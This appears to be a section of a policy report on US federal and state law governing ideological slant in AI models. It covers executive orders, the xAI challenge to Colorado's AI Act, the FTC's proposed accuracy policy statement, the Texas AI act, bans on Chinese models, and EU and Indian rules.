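| FTC policy statement (proposed) | Companies that market AI | Undisclosed ideological steering | FTC | Orders to stop, fines for breaking them |
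| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) | Developers and users of decision-making AI | No ban on slant; possible liability for discrimination | State attorney general | Consumer-protection penalties |
| Texas AI act (in force) | Developers and deployers | AI meant solely to impair constitutional rights; intentional unlawful discrimination | State attorney general | Fines of up to $200,000 per violation |
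| Defence authorisation act for 2026 (in force) | Pentagon and its contractors | Using DeepSeek's AI | No special right to sue | Removal |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies | Using listed AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | No special right to sue | Removal |

### Pressure from federal officials

On the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). He accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress speech, and barred federal agencies and their staff from conduct "that would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen". The order does not mention AI, but it is broad enough to apply if a federal official threatened OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers.

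The order adds little to the First Amendment, though. The word "unconstitutionally" keeps the line the courts had already drawn between persuasion and threats. Nobody can use the order to sue the government, so Anthropic had no claim under it when it sued over the Pentagon's measures a year later. The only concrete task it set was for the attorney general to investigate what agencies had done over the previous four years, under the Biden administration. WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that mean?* reported that legal and political experts saw a risk of reprisals against civil servants and against researchers who study propaganda.

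A person threatened by a federal official can ask a court to stop the threats but can rarely get damages. Section 1983, a civil-rights statute, lets people sue state and local officials for money, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages from a Border Patrol agent for allegedly retaliating against the innkeeper's speech.

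The White House released a legislative framework for Congress on March 20, 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it recommends stopping agencies from influencing content moderation for ideological or partisan reasons and letting individuals sue when the government coerces an AI platform. PJ Media's *Trump’s National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the framework's passage on redress for agency efforts to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". The framework is not binding, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that it does not explain how to turn the proposals into law.

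The law's effect would depend heavily on whether Congress exempted government purchasing. An agency that buys a model on condition that it avoid "ideological dogmas" is, in a sense, dictating what the model tells people, so without an exemption a vendor could try to use the new right against Trump's own order on "woke" AI. With an exemption, the law would not restrict contract terms, which are probably the government's strongest means of influencing a developer.

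Members of Congress had proposed similar legal claims before the framework appeared. Senator Rand Paul's Free Speech Protection Act, reintroduced in 2025, would forbid federal employees and contractors from directing online platforms to censor protected speech. It would also let people sue agencies and individual officials, and require public reports on agencies' contacts with platforms. Paul wrote it with social media in mind, so a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's developer counts as a platform. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a second bill, the JAWBONE Act, which would let people seek damages for this kind of government pressure.

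A right to damages would help a company that received a threatening letter more than it would help the company's users. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not show that officials had caused their posts to disappear, and Congress cannot waive the constitutional rule that required them to show it. Paul's reporting requirement might help users more than the right to sue, because it could give them the evidence they lack.

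Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when any of these bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse. Republicans designed most of the proposals in response to the Biden administration, but Democrats now have their own reasons to want one, including the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A narrow bill on coercion is therefore one of the few AI measures that both parties might support. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI. Democrats could do both without the president's agreement.

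The elections do not affect the executive orders, which stay in force until a president revokes them or a court blocks them.

### Do anti-discrimination laws make models lie?

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the order, titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he argued that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a 2024 Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently.

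The Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions did not discriminate. This covered unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral works out worse for one group. The law did not regulate chatbots' political opinions.

Preventing disparate impact can make a model more or less truthful, depending on the data. Suppose a hiring tool learns to predict job performance from supervisors' past ratings. Two groups of workers perform equally well, averaging 70 out of 100, but prejudiced supervisors gave one group an average rating of 65. The tool will predict an average of 65 for that group, so adding five points will make its predictions more accurate. If the group's performance had actually averaged 65, adding five points would make the predictions less accurate.

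A developer often cannot tell which case it faces, and one that fears a lawsuit may apply the correction anyway, so Trump's "may even" is defensible. But a company can reduce disparate impact without changing any predictions. An employer could drop a requirement unrelated to the job or lower the score needed for an interview. The theory shows only that a badly drafted duty could make some outputs less accurate, which is a much weaker claim than that anti-discrimination law requires false ones.

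A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told agencies to oppose state AI laws in other ways. The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Commerce Department had to list the most burdensome ones, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs", and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt states' own purchases and use of AI, so under that plan California could still set neutrality or fairness conditions for the models its offices buy.

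The White House included the override in its March 2026 framework. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes its call for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as an unenacted proposal. A broad override will probably be harder to pass in a Democratic Congress, since Democratic officials lead most of the states defending these laws.

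### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on April 9, 2026. xAI argued that the law would force developers to rebuild their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state prefers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists claims that the law compels speech, discriminates by viewpoint, burdens users' speech and unlawfully regulates commerce in other states.

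The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) made a different argument from xAI's. It alleged that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups by race and sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

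The exemption is easier to attack, because a law against discrimination that permits some kinds of it is open to objection whatever its effect on accuracy. The press release omits xAI's free-speech claim. That claim would be awkward for the administration, because if a court held that model outputs are protected speech and that Colorado therefore cannot make developers change them, developers could use the ruling against the FTC.

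No court ruled on these arguments in the spring. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general to pause enforcement. The pause was to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes as a narrower framework for automated decision-making technology. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

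Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the attorney general had proposed detailed rules and would hold a hearing on October 26. Mills also described enforcement as still suspended because of xAI's suit. The parties agreed to that pause for the old law, so it is unclear how far it protects companies under the new one, SB 26-189. A challenge to a repealed law usually becomes moot, so xAI would probably have to challenge SB 26-189 to get a ruling on its claims. No court appears to have decided whether either law forces models to give false answers.

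### The FTC's proposal

Trump gave the FTC until March 11, 2026 to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The agency published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, nearly four months late. Its commissioners approved the proposal for public comment by 2 votes to 0 (FTC, 2026). The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

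Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies state or imply that their products try to give the best answer to what the user asked, and customers reasonably believe them. A developer that secretly trains its model to serve an ideological aim therefore misleads its customers, and it violates Section 5 of the FTC Act if the aim would matter to them. Hallucinations, or false statements that a model produces by mistake, are not violations by themselves. Because the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, a slant that a model picked up from web text would probably not be a violation either.

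A developer could protect itself by disclosing the aim, but a notice in the terms of service might not be enough if the company's marketing still left the impression that the model gave the most accurate answer it could. This standard is tougher than the one in the order on "woke" AI, which accepts judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user. The proposal also covers every company that markets AI, not only those that sell to the government. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls the theory "fairly aggressive" for an administration that wants less AI regulation.

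The basic idea is sound when a company falsely advertises its chatbot as neutral, and the FTC has long pursued false advertising. The same reasoning would apply to the update that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation, if xAI had intended it. A good test of the FTC's neutrality would be whether it would bring such a case as readily as one about DEI.

It is hard to decide what counts as a distortion. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are too vague, and that the FTC would be punishing editorial choices. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is strong when a company has made a specific promise, but weak when the FTC only infers a promise from the nature of the product, because the agency could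 then infer the same promise for every chatbot on the market.

The claim about state law is even weaker. The FTC accepts that its statute does not expressly override state laws, but argues that it does so implicitly when obeying a state law would mean deceiving customers. Yet a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it adjusts outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. By the FTC's reasoning, a clear disclosure removes the deception and most of the conflict. Arnold & Porter note that the agency could still argue that state laws obstruct the federal statute's purpose by pushing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

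BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, and a court would not have to accept the FTC's view of state law even if the statement became final. A final statement would first affect lawyers advising developers, who would have to weigh a possible FTC investigation against a possible state one.

### The states' reply

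The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC on July 31 to drop the proposal. In a joint letter from the office of the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), they argued that a model has no neutral output for states to corrupt, because developers shape every answer through their choice of data, training and instructions. The attorneys general also wrote that developers already block some accurate outputs, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, and that customers expect a product to comply with the law.

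Their best example reverses the FTC's theory. If a company sells a tool for lawfully screening job applicants and the tool rejects older people, the customer has been deceived because nobody corrected the tool. The federal government has pursued such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with iTutorGroup for $365,000 in 2023 after the company's software screened out applicants above a certain age. In February 2026, the Justice Department settled with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded American workers.

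These cases show that some anti-discrimination duties are compatible with honest output. They do not fully refute the Colorado theory, because both involved excluding people outright, while the administration's complaint is mainly about unintentional differences between groups. The attorneys general also went too far in writing that none of the corrections reduces accuracy, since the five-point correction in the hiring example helped only because the ratings were unfair.

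Their argument about legal authority is stronger. They cited Supreme Court decisions holding that an agency can override state law only within the power Congress has given it, and noted that this part of the FTC Act has no provision for overriding state law. States have enforced their own consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws alongside the act for decades.

### What Texas kept and what it dropped

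Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing rights guaranteed by the US Constitution. It also forbids systems intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, but specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. That wording avoids the main federal objection to Colorado's law.

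An earlier version of the law would have barred AI systems that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint, and stopped online services from using AI to remove or restrict users because of their political speech. Legislators removed both provisions before passage. The one on online services resembled the Texas social media law at issue in *Moody*, so it would have faced the same constitutional objections.

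The remaining provision has little to do with a chatbot's slant, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies and few developers aim solely to impair constitutional rights. It might apply to a tool that a state office built purely to find and silence its critics. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so people who think a model has infringed their rights cannot sue under it. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

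### Chinese models in government

American limits on Chinese models mostly depend on who made the model, so officials need not prove that its answers are slanted. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because its app sends users' data to China. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Officials can grant exceptions.

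The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend this approach to the whole executive branch. A federal council would publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

The Republican chairs of two House committees called for wider limits in a report on November 20, 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they were alarmed that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had adopted Chinese open-weight models. They want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report has no legal force, and they will lose their chairmanships in January, but bipartisan support for earlier restrictions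 suggests the idea will survive the change of majority.

Banning models by country of origin is simple, and it makes sense for censorship that remains in a model after someone downloads it, but it is imprecise. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original had avoided, and a strict ban could exclude that version. It would also not cover the American models that refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping. An agency concerned about a model's output on China has to test the model, regardless of its origin.

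### Europe and other democracies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not require models to be politically neutral. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality and human oversight. An ordinary chatbot with an unintended left lean would probably fall outside both provisions. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their risks to elections and public debate, but it doesn't set a standard of political balance either.

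European regulators have so far relied mostly on warnings. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers and found that they recommended one of the same two parties more than half the time, whatever the user's views. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice.

India has probably come closest to directly forbidding slanted output. When its technology ministry withdrew the permission requirement in March 2024, it still issued an advisory telling platforms that their AI models should not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The advisory did not define bias, so a minister offended by an answer about the prime minister could cite it as easily as a voter who had received slanted advice.
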